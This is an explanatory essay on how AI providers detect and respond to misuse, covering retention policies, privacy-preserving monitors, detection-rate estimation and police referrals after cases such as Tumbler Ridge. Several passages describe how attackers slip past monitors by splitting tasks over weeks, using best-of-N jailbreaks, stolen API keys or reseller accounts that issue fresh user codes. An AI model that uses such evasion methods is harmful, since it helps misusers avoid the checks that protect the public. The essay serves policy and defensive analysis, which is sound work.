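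Some attackers avoid having to open new accounts by using someone else's. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen API keys, and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. Flags from such a campaign count against the keys' legitimate owners, and banning their accounts would punish the victims of the theft.

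A ban may also come after the attacker no longer needs the provider. One user had Claude write the software for a surveillance system in Mali that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped further help with its design but did not shut it down. A group developing guided weapons in Yemen had also built simulation tools that don't depend on Claude.

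Nobody has published the share of banned users who return, move elsewhere or give up. A provider can't distinguish someone who stopped from someone who returned unrecognised. The known cases show that some determined users come back, but not how common this is. Most people banned for a few attempts out of curiosity may stop, and they would not appear in a threat report.

### How cases get into the reports

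Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. That choice suits a report meant to help investigators recognise new threats, but readers can't tell from the number of cases which kinds of misuse are growing. A company also has reasons to prefer cases in which it caught someone over attacks it learned about from the victims.

Even a complete list of banned users would leave out the attackers who escaped. Suppose 900 careless groups each have a 50% chance of getting caught and 100 careful groups each have a 5% chance. On average, the provider catches 450 careless groups and 5 careful ones. Careful groups make up about 1% of those caught but about 17% of those that escape. The many blunders in the published cases may reflect this bias, since an attacker who never uploads a work report is harder to find.

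Tips from outside show some of what providers miss. Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations in its September report after receiving a tip. One tip came from researchers studying the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and concerned propaganda in the Central African Republic. The other came from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned group returning to its service, and led Anthropic to a campaign in Kenya. Anthropic hadn't found either operation when the tips arrived, though it might have eventually.

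### Figures that would reveal the detection rate

No provider publishes how many attempts attackers make before detection. To estimate d, an outsider would need the number of detections and the total number of attempts, including those by people who were never caught.

Leaving out people who were never caught can make a monitor look much better than it is. If a provider caught 50 campaigns after an average of 400 requests each, d would appear to be 50 in 20,000, or 0.25%. If another 50 campaigns had each finished undetected after 1,000 requests, the true rate would be 50 in 70,000, or about 0.07%. In the earlier example of a ten-step campaign with a 5% chance of success per attempt, the attacker would finish 87% of the time at the true rate, compared with 61% at the apparent rate.

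Providers could start by publishing, for each campaign they caught, the number of requests, refusals, flags and accounts before the first ban, and the time from the first harmful request to that ban. Providers now publish such details only occasionally. Anthropic, for instance, reports that Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian hacker but was less consistent when the hacker divided the work into smaller sessions. This gives some idea of a, the chance of success, but not of d. The EU reports include how long companies take to respond to complaints, which doesn't measure d either.

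Undetected campaigns are harder to count, but providers could use tips from outsiders to estimate the share they miss. If outsiders reported 50 campaigns and the provider had already found 20 of them, its monitoring would be catching roughly 40%. This estimate works only if outsiders are no more likely to notice campaigns that are easy for the monitor to catch. Providers could also search old records whenever they discover a new method of attack and count the earlier uses they had missed.

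The most direct approach would be to run red-team tests from ordinary accounts without telling the enforcement team. The provider would then know about every test attempt, including the ones its monitors missed.

Outsiders would also need to know what share of banned users the provider later recognises under a new identity, to learn whether detection ends a campaign or only closes an account. Anthropic already breaks down its child-safety reports by how it found the material. In the first half of 2026, 12,614 of the 15,079 reports came from matching uploads against known images. A similar breakdown of bans by reason and detection method would show how many concern weapons or hacking. Providers could publish all these figures as averages, several months late, without revealing their current thresholds to attackers.

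## Privacy commitments and records that are never kept

A provider that discovers a new method of attack can search for earlier uses only in the records it still has. Providers eventually delete most conversations, and some business customers have contracts under which the provider stores no text. A refused request from such a customer may leave nothing for an investigator to read.

### What each company keeps

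The table shows how long each company keeps conversations that its safety systems have not flagged, with the date of the terms in brackets. The 2025 figures may have changed since.

| | Consumers | Ordinary API customers | Customers with zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days (2025) | Usually up to 30 days (November 2026) | No text (November 2026) |
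| Anthropic | Up to 30 days in back-end storage, or five years if the user allows training (October 2025) | At least 30 days on its strongest models (November 2026) | No text on most models, but normally 30 days on the strongest (November 2026) |
| Google | 18 months by default (2025) | 55 days (2025) | No text, for approved cloud customers (2025) |
| Microsoft | 18 months by default (2025) | Up to 30 days (2025) | No text, for approved customers (2025) |

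Companies can keep flagged content much longer. Anthropic keeps it for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, and its October 2025 consumer terms set the same limits. OpenAI may keep API logs beyond 30 days, with no stated upper limit, if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Google's 2025 terms allowed it to keep consumer chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them.

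These exceptions help more against jailbreaks than against task splitting. A blunt request for a weapon triggers a flag, so the provider can still read it a year later. The pieces of a split task look harmless, so they trigger no flag and the provider deletes them on schedule. If an attacker sends ten such pieces, one a week, a monitor with only the last 30 days of text never has more than five of them at once.

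Zero data retention has exceptions too. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review, because US law requires it to report them. It can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer for specific models, after giving written notice. In one version of this withdrawal, OpenAI stores the customer's text encrypted, and employees read it only if the law requires them to. In the other, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, employees may read whatever the classifiers flag.

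The written notice is fair to an innocent customer, but an attacker who receives it learns that OpenAI has become suspicious. By then, OpenAI no longer has the text of the earlier requests.

### Evidence without stored text

A provider can still check each request before discarding it. Apps normally resend the earlier messages of a conversation with each new one, so this check can cover the whole conversation so far. But the customer's software controls what is resent, so an attacker can leave out a request that the model refused. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction individually.

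The provider can also keep a score and delete the text. Anthropic retains its classifiers' results even for customers with zero data retention, to enforce its usage policy. Wald's test could run on such a record, since it needs only the current total for each account. Isak and Dressman's tally would also work if the provider marked off the attack components after each session and then deleted the answers.

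Nobody can check a classifier's score once the conversation's text is gone. An account with six biology flags might belong to a virologist who asked six different questions or to an attacker who worded one request six ways. When Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier in August 2026, it could rescore any conversation it still had, but old scores without text would still reflect the old classifier's mistakes.

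Some monitors that link requests across accounts store lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that software could recover 92% of short texts exactly from such lists, so a provider that kept only the numbers would still have to protect them almost as carefully as the conversations.

A third option is to make the customer responsible for its own users. OpenAI requires this of customers with zero data retention, and its *Build with child safety in mind* makes developers responsible for their users' compliance with the law. A bank knows which employee sent a request and can ask why, but a small app developer may know only a user's email address and have nobody to review alerts. A customer that exists to misuse the model won't report itself.

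| What the provider keeps | Evidence about one conversation | Evidence about one account | Evidence across accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text for 30 days | Full | Full, for 30 days | Full, for 30 days, if it can link the requests |
| Nothing after an immediate check | Only what the app resends | None | None |
| Only scores | The score | Number, type and timing of flags | Only matches in account details or timing |
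| Nothing, but the customer keeps the text | Full, if the customer shares it | Full, if the customer shares it | Little, unless customers compare records |

### Thousands of users behind one account

When an app sends all its users' requests through one account, one attacker's flags can count against everyone. For example, if an app has 10,000 innocent users, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag in a given month, and one attacker who triggers ten flags that month, the provider receives about 20 flags on a single account. If it banned accounts after five flags, it would cut off the 10,000 innocent users along with the attacker.

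Safety identifiers for each end user, such as "user_123456" in OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, solve this problem if the developer is honest. The provider would then find one identifier with ten flags and about ten identifiers with one flag each, and it could block the first without knowing the person's name. The identifiers also make scores more useful for customers whose text the provider doesn't store.

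A dishonest reseller can defeat this system by giving the attacker a new code for every request. Ten flagged requests from the attacker then look like false alarms about ten innocent people. Even when developers are honest, someone who uses two apps will normally have two unrelated codes, so the provider can't add up that person's flags.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* (November 2026) limits resale more directly. It offers some customers temporary zero data retention on versions of Claude Fable, but only for internal business applications. Companies that build products on Claude need separate terms with Anthropic before they can offer zero data retention to their own business customers. These limits seem sensible after the biology case in which banned scientists kept reaching Claude through business partners with zero data retention.

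Selling AI models through cloud companies can also divide the evidence of misuse. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company operates Anthropic's new monitoring system and all the data stays with that company. An attacker who used both services would leave part of the record with each company.

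### The case for deleting conversations

Law firms, hospitals and banks hold other people's confidential information, and many can't share it with another company without breaking a rule or a contract. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports feedback from more than 100 businesses. For these businesses, adding a company that stores data means notifying all their customers and updating contracts. Many must also follow rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so Anthropic's staff would be the wrong people to review them, even if the review was useful.

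EU data-protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it for a stated purpose. It sets no fixed time limit. Preventing misuse can be a legitimate purpose, but a provider has to justify the period it chooses. Keeping everyone's chats for two years would be harder to justify than keeping only flagged chats for that long.

Stored conversations can also leak. If the yearly risk of a breach stays the same, doubling the retention period roughly doubles the number of conversations a thief could take, nearly all of them from people who never tried to misuse the system.

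Courts can demand stored conversations too. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including chats users had erased. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it never had their data, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the two sides, which the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved. In a separate dispute, a judge in January 2026 upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

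The case interrupted ordinary deletion for more than four months, even though it had nothing to do with misuse. A provider that keeps chats for safety reasons can't guarantee that nobody will use them for anything else.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic decided in 2026 that its strongest models were too dangerous to offer without storing prompts and answers. The company says its leadership received an internal report on 29 March about how longer retention could improve its safeguards. From 9 June, businesses that wanted to use Claude Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5 had to let Anthropic, or the cloud company they used, keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. The terms for other Claude models did not change.

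Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* uses two kinds of attack to explain the rule. The first is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. A monitor that keeps no record of earlier requests can block 299 variations and still assess the 300th as if it were the first. The second is spying or data extortion spread over many requests. Pogorelec cites a recent operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys between sessions.

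The rule came with limits on who could read the text. By default, no Anthropic employee can. A small group of approved reviewers can get access if, for example, the automated system flags something, and the company records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

Many businesses still declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of AI reasoning, refused to run its verified test on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic wrote in August that the rule was unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt it, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported.

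OpenAI did not follow, announcing on 19 August that it could monitor its most capable models while continuing to offer zero data retention. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it had a similar system ready. The 30-day rule remains the default, but the exception suggests that it is hard for one company to keep more data than its rivals. Anthropic can withdraw the exception, including in response to misuse.

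### Monitoring text that employees can't read

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, stores the text either on the customer's own infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Automated software looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's head of product policy gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. When the software raises an alert, the customer gets the full alert, but OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the suspected activity.

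Anthropic's equivalent, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November 2026. Conversations stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of them for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer and contain no prompts or answers, so the customer's staff have to look up the conversations themselves. The customer now has to find people to handle these alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

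This arrangement works well when a hacker has stolen a bank's API key, since the bank wants to know and can cancel the key. It works much less well when the customer is the attacker, because the attacker would learn from the alert what the monitor had detected. OpenAI's version protects the provider somewhat better in that case, since the provider can use the category and severity to decide whether to act.

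An attacker who spreads a task across several customers' products might also escape both systems, unless the software can compare records from different customers.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it". The monitoring software has to decrypt the text to read it, wherever the text is. When the companies announced their plans, neither had published an independent audit or addressed whether a court could demand a customer's logs in a lawsuit against the AI company.

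Confidential computing could make the promise easier to check. The processor keeps a program's memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The hardware also signs a statement of exactly which program it is running, a step called remote attestation. A customer could then confirm that the monitor was the one an auditor had approved, and that it could send out only a category and a severity.

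Apple has used a similar design for some of its AI features since 2024, so sealed computing can work in a large consumer service. But in October 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from several leading sealed processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a provider or cloud company has.

Another approach is to let analysts study summaries instead of conversations. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation without private details, groups similar summaries and hides groups that are too small. In a test on artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam. But the minimum group size that protects an individual's privacy would also hide a lone attacker with an unusual request.

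These results show that the components work, but not how effectively sealed monitoring catches misuse. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false positive rate. A fair test would run the same simulated campaigns against a monitor whose flags employees can investigate and one whose flags they can't, then compare how many campaigns each monitor stopped.

By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have a system that investigates possible cyberattacks across many users with little or no human involvement. If such a system ran inside sealed hardware, a provider could follow a campaign for weeks without any employee reading a conversation.

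However, mistakes would be harder to correct. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals among the unsolved problems, along with incidents and software updates. Under OpenAI's system, a customer who wants to contest a decision can choose to share the relevant text. But a law firm that the monitor has wrongly flagged might be unable to do that without revealing the client secrets it was trying to protect.

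## Reporting users to the police: cases and legal duties

In a police referral, a provider chooses to report a user to the authorities without being ordered to. The police may be able to stop an attack, while a ban only stops the user from using the service. The provider has to decide how much evidence it needs before making a referral, often with little idea of who the user is or what the police already know about them.

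### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", which it required for a referral to the police.

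OpenAI had published a similar rule. It allowed the company to refer a case to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered telling the police.

Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), an advertisement by a law firm seeking clients, repeats further details from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact the police, but company leaders decided against it. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that referring too many users to the police could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

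On 10 February 2026, about eight months after the ban, the user killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school before killing herself. Once her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for recognising banned users had missed. OpenAI reported the account to the police.

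Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, and O'Leary sent her letter two days later. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account now. Some months earlier, the company had started revising its referral criteria with experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user hasn't mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack.

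OpenAI also committed in the letter to keep improving its criteria with the Canadian government, set up direct contacts with Canadian police and point distressed users to local help. It promised to get better at recognising banned users who return and to periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The policy OpenAI published three days later still requires an "imminent and credible risk", so the main change seems to be in what counts as evidence of one. Outsiders can't tell how much lower the threshold is in practice.

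The ban closed the attacker's account but didn't stop her from opening another. It may also have made later warning signs harder to interpret. OpenAI hadn't linked the two accounts, so anyone who reviewed the second would have started without the flags from June.

A referral might not have prevented the shooting. According to CP24, the police had already dealt with the attacker several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. But that history is also a strong reason for OpenAI to have told them, because alarming messages mean more to officers who already have a file on the person who wrote them. Without a referral, neither OpenAI nor the police had both the conversations and the history, so neither could judge the whole case.

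If OpenAI was using the looser criteria before February, it might also have had a second chance to act by applying them to accounts it had already banned for violence. Reviewing those accounts again would have taken far less work than searching all conversations, because staff had already identified them.

### Arrests after a provider's report

Anthropic's best-documented referral led to an arrest within days. On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day, she allegedly wrote that she had a new gun. Investigators wrote in the arrest report that Anthropic monitors for key phrases and threatening content (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). The messages were severe enough to go to human reviewers, who reported them to law enforcement.

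Deputies arrested the woman at her home, and by 30 September she faced a felony charge. In *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, Wilkins (2026) describes the charge as a second-degree felony, which carries up to 15 years in prison in Florida. According to the sheriff, she later said she uses AI like a "diary".

The charge is only an allegation, and a court might have to decide whether section 836.10 of Florida's statutes covers a message to a chatbot. The section applies to threats sent in a way that another person may view, and people at the company normally read chatbot messages only if a monitor flags them.

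*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another Anthropic referral within six weeks of the Florida one. A user in San Francisco had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Any business might call the police about a threat to its own leader, so this case is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats threats to strangers.

Anthropic has published no threshold for referrals. Its privacy policy lets it share data with the police if it believes in good faith that sharing is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. The policy doesn't require the harm to be imminent, and it doesn't oblige Anthropic to report anything. The Florida messages mentioned a target and a weapon, so they would probably have met OpenAI's old threshold as well.

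OpenAI's referrals have also led to arrests. According to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), a Florida man allegedly gave ChatGPT detailed plans to murder his ex-girlfriend, and police arrested him after OpenAI told the FBI. In Brazil, a 36-year-old farmer allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry.

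The Brazilian authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him in August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that's true, it is a serious gap, because the replies could help show whether he was writing fiction, responding to a suggestion or asking for practical help.

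All these cases involve alleged statements about violence. None required a provider to detect task splitting.

### How many users OpenAI reports

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. At that rate, it would make about 800 a year, or less than one per million users on a service with a billion users. Rijo points out that OpenAI didn't say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The company says its referrals are disrupting violent plots, but it linked to only two news reports to support this.

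Few referrals seem to become public. The Florida threat against the sheriff's office was at least the third AI conversation to reach the police since August, according to a Tom's Hardware article relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). The known cases may therefore be unusual, perhaps because they involved especially explicit threats.

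OpenAI reports cases involving child sexual abuse far more often than it makes police referrals. In the first half of 2026, it filed about 300 child-safety reports for every police referral it would make in six months at its third-quarter rate. The number of reports isn't the number of people reported, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image.

The police rarely approach OpenAI first in an emergency. Governments made ten emergency requests for user data in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026. Investigators can ask only about people they already have some reason to look for, so they depend on referrals to learn about anyone else.

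OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Besides the number of referrals, it would be useful to know how often the police found a real threat and how many people committed violence after OpenAI had reviewed their accounts and decided not to report them.

### What the law requires and permits

Whether a provider must report a user depends on the type of harm and the country.

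| Rule | What triggers it | Effect on an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| US, 18 U.S.C. 2258A | Knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material, child sex trafficking or enticement of a child | Must report to a national clearing house |
| US, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8) | Good-faith belief that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | May tell the government |
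| EU, Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a past, present or likely crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Must promptly tell the authorities, if it is a hosting service |
| California, *Tarasoff* and later law | A patient's serious threat of violence against an identifiable victim | Applies to psychotherapists; uncertain for AI companies |
| Canada, Bill C-34 | Crisis situations | Would have to take "emergency measures" if the bill becomes law |

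In the US, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children is the clearing house for child abuse reports, which it passes to the police. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000, or up to $1 million for a repeated failure. The law also protects providers from most lawsuits over their reports.

Section 2258A doesn't require providers to search for this material, but OpenAI and others choose to. The lack of a requirement helps prosecutors, because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not searches a company makes for its own reasons. If Congress ordered companies to search everyone's chats, defendants could argue that the companies were acting for the government and ask courts to exclude the evidence.

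Federal law gives providers more freedom over threats of violence. Section 2702(b)(8) is an exception to the Stored Communications Act's limits on disclosing users' messages. The exception depends on the provider's good-faith belief, so a referral can be lawful even if the danger was not real. If the act turns out not to cover chatbots, a provider wouldn't need the exception, but its own privacy promises and other laws would still apply.

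Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets a lower threshold for reporting than OpenAI's policy. A suspicion is enough, and the crime only has to be likely, not imminent. If the provider can't tell which EU country is concerned, it can inform the authorities where it is based or Europol, the EU's police agency. Providers don't have to look for such crimes, because Article 8 rules out a general duty to monitor.

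Like the duty to give reasons for a ban, this duty covers only hosting services, so it may not apply to chatbots. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* says the company submits reports under Articles 15 and 24 of the act, so OpenAI evidently accepts that the act covers some of its services. If Article 18 applies to ChatGPT and the reviewers suspected that a crime was likely, OpenAI might have had to report an account like the one in Tumbler Ridge if the case had arisen in Europe.

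### The duty to protect

In 1969, a student at the University of California told a campus therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens.

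People don't usually have a legal duty to control strangers or warn their victims. The court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. An AI company could reply that it provides software, has no professional relationship with its users and can't assess someone from their messages alone. Lawyers for victims could answer that OpenAI's staff had reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account to decide whether to call the police, and some people use ChatGPT much as they would a therapist.

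Victims might also argue that a company takes on a duty to protect people when it reviews an account. American courts sometimes hold that anyone who takes on the task of protecting others must do it with reasonable care, even if they had no duty to start. But if reviewing an account creates this duty, a company can reduce its legal risk by reviewing fewer accounts, which would make the public less safe.

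Whether the victim could be identified also matters. In 1980, the California Supreme Court rejected a claim against a county that had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs might therefore need evidence that the conversations pointed to the school or to particular people.

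One lawsuit against OpenAI looks closer to *Tarasoff* in this respect. A woman alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. Staff reviewed the account the next day, when it included a chat called "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says OpenAI failed to warn the people in his chats or suspend his access.

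Most of the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are in California, where OpenAI is based. On 2 September, teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed claims that OpenAI had made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the victims' lawsuits. It argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the cases involve the province's policing, mental-health care, gun rules and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If OpenAI wins on this point, a California court may never decide whether the company had a duty to report the attacker.

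British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September, alleging that company leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province wants damages, partly to pay for a replacement school and mental-health care, and a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Proof that leaders overruled their staff would make the decision look worse, but it wouldn't establish that the law required OpenAI to notify the police.

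Other cases concern what a chatbot told its user as well as what the company failed to report. Florida's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University. The father of a man who killed himself after long conversations with Gemini has sued Google. Google has replied that Gemini referred the son to a crisis line several times, according to Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole*.

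### Canadian proposals and new state laws

Canada's federal privacy law already let companies disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. OpenAI could have told the police about the Tumbler Ridge account if it had judged the situation an emergency. The political debate since February has been about whether to require such disclosures rather than just allow them.

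Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. According to the government's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the bill would require chatbot services to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour and to "implement emergency measures in crisis situations". A new Digital Safety Commission could audit companies and penalise those that don't comply.

Emergency measures could mean anything from showing a helpline number to calling the police. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) expected later regulations to settle most of the details and thought the new rules were probably several years away, even if parliament passed the bill quickly. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

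A duty to report private conversations would raise constitutional questions in Canada too. Department of Justice Canada's review of the bill's effects on rights, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages. A duty to report only serious threats that staff have already read would probably be easier to defend than a duty to search every chat for them.

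American states have mostly started by regulating how AI companies respond to suicidal users. New York's 2025 law on AI companions and California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including directing them to crisis services. Neither law requires companies to report these users to the police.

California's SB 53, which applies more directly to misuse, requires developers of advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

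SB 53's narrow definition of an incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but not every attempt by a user to cause such harm. A developer that bans someone for seeking help with a biological weapon might therefore have nothing to report under this law, even if that person can still try elsewhere.

### Where to set the threshold

The strongest reason to lower the reporting threshold is that a missed warning can lead to many deaths, while most referrals should take the police a few hours. Officers can also check whether a user owns guns or has a history of violence, which a provider usually can't. A report that looks weak to the provider may give the police the evidence they need to complete a case.

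A lower threshold also means many more false alarms. Suppose a provider's staff review 100,000 alarming accounts a year, and 20 of these users will later attack someone. A high threshold leads to 1,000 referrals, including 10 of the future attackers. A lower one leads to 20,000, including 16. The lower threshold adds 19,000 referrals to reach six more attackers, or about 3,200 for each.

Suppose the police prevent half of the attacks they hear about, so the looser threshold prevents three more attacks a year. If one referral in 1,000 leads to a death or serious injury, for example because an encounter with officers goes wrong, the extra referrals cause 19 a year. If the rate is one in 100,000, they cause about one every five years. All these figures are invented, but they show that the best threshold depends heavily on what the police do with a report.

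Visits from armed officers can be dangerous for people in distress. In The Washington Post's count of fatal shootings by US police, about one in five of those killed had shown signs of mental illness. The police can reduce this risk by checking their records before a visit and by sending a mental-health worker where possible. Companies can't control whether the police take these precautions, especially in countries where they have no contacts.

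People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it could lead to an arrest. Some would lose a useful source of support, and the provider would lose the chance to direct them to better help. There is some evidence of a similar problem in therapy. In a 2014 comparison of US states, the economist Griffin Edwards found that laws requiring therapists to warn of dangerous patients increased homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients hid their violent thoughts or therapists avoided risky patients.

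That is only one study, it covers a different relationship, and states did not adopt these laws at random. Chatbot users also have less reason than patients to expect confidentiality. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that more reporting always prevents more violence.

A provider can sometimes contact someone other than the police. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), since July 2026 OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. That October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that it might pause an account after several such chats. These measures could help with cases that are worrying but well short of an emergency. But a parent may be the intended victim, and someone whose account is paused can open another.

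### Slow biological and cyber misuse

Rules for reporting imminent violence don't suit an attack that takes months to prepare. Suppose a group needs ten months to make a biological weapon, and investigators who know about the plan have a 20% chance of stopping it each month. If the provider reports the group at the start, investigators have an 89% chance of stopping it. If the provider waits until the attack is two weeks away, the chance is about 11%.

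The provider might never see signs that an attack is imminent. The group may have asked its last question months earlier, and its conversations may not reveal when or where it will act. The threshold for reporting biological misuse should therefore depend more on how much harm the user could cause and how strong the evidence is, and less on how soon the harm would happen.

Referrals could also make detection much more effective against attackers who can replace banned accounts. Suppose that in the ten-step campaign, with a 5% chance of success and a 1% risk of detection per attempt, only the police can stop the attacker. If each detection has a 5% chance of leading them to do so, the attacker finishes the campaign 91% of the time. If that chance is 50%, the attacker finishes 39% of the time.

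But early evidence of biological misuse is often ambiguous, as it was in Anthropic's five cases. Sending local officers to question a virologist about a grant application would probably achieve little and could end the virologist's career.

A specialised agency would be a better recipient of these reports. US government guidance from 2010 advised companies that sell synthetic DNA to contact the FBI's local coordinator for weapons of mass destruction if they couldn't resolve their concerns about an order. AI companies could do the same with suspicious biology accounts. The coordinator could check with scientists and other agencies before anyone approached the user.

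Banks' suspicious activity reports offer a model, since US law protects banks from lawsuits for filing them. A similar system for AI companies would need a narrow definition of what to report, or companies could file unnecessary reports to protect themselves, as banks do.

Most hacking and fraud doesn't threaten anyone's life, so the US emergency exception wouldn't apply, though an attack on a hospital might qualify. Without such an emergency, a provider may need another legal basis for disclosing messages, such as protecting its own property or responding to a court order. It could still warn a target without revealing the attacker's messages. During an intrusion, a warning may help more than a police report, since the target can close the security gap immediately and the hackers may live abroad.

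When Anthropic disrupts an operation, it shares intelligence about it with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". This wording lets the company respond differently to very different cases, but the public can't tell from it when Anthropic will report a hacker or a biologist.

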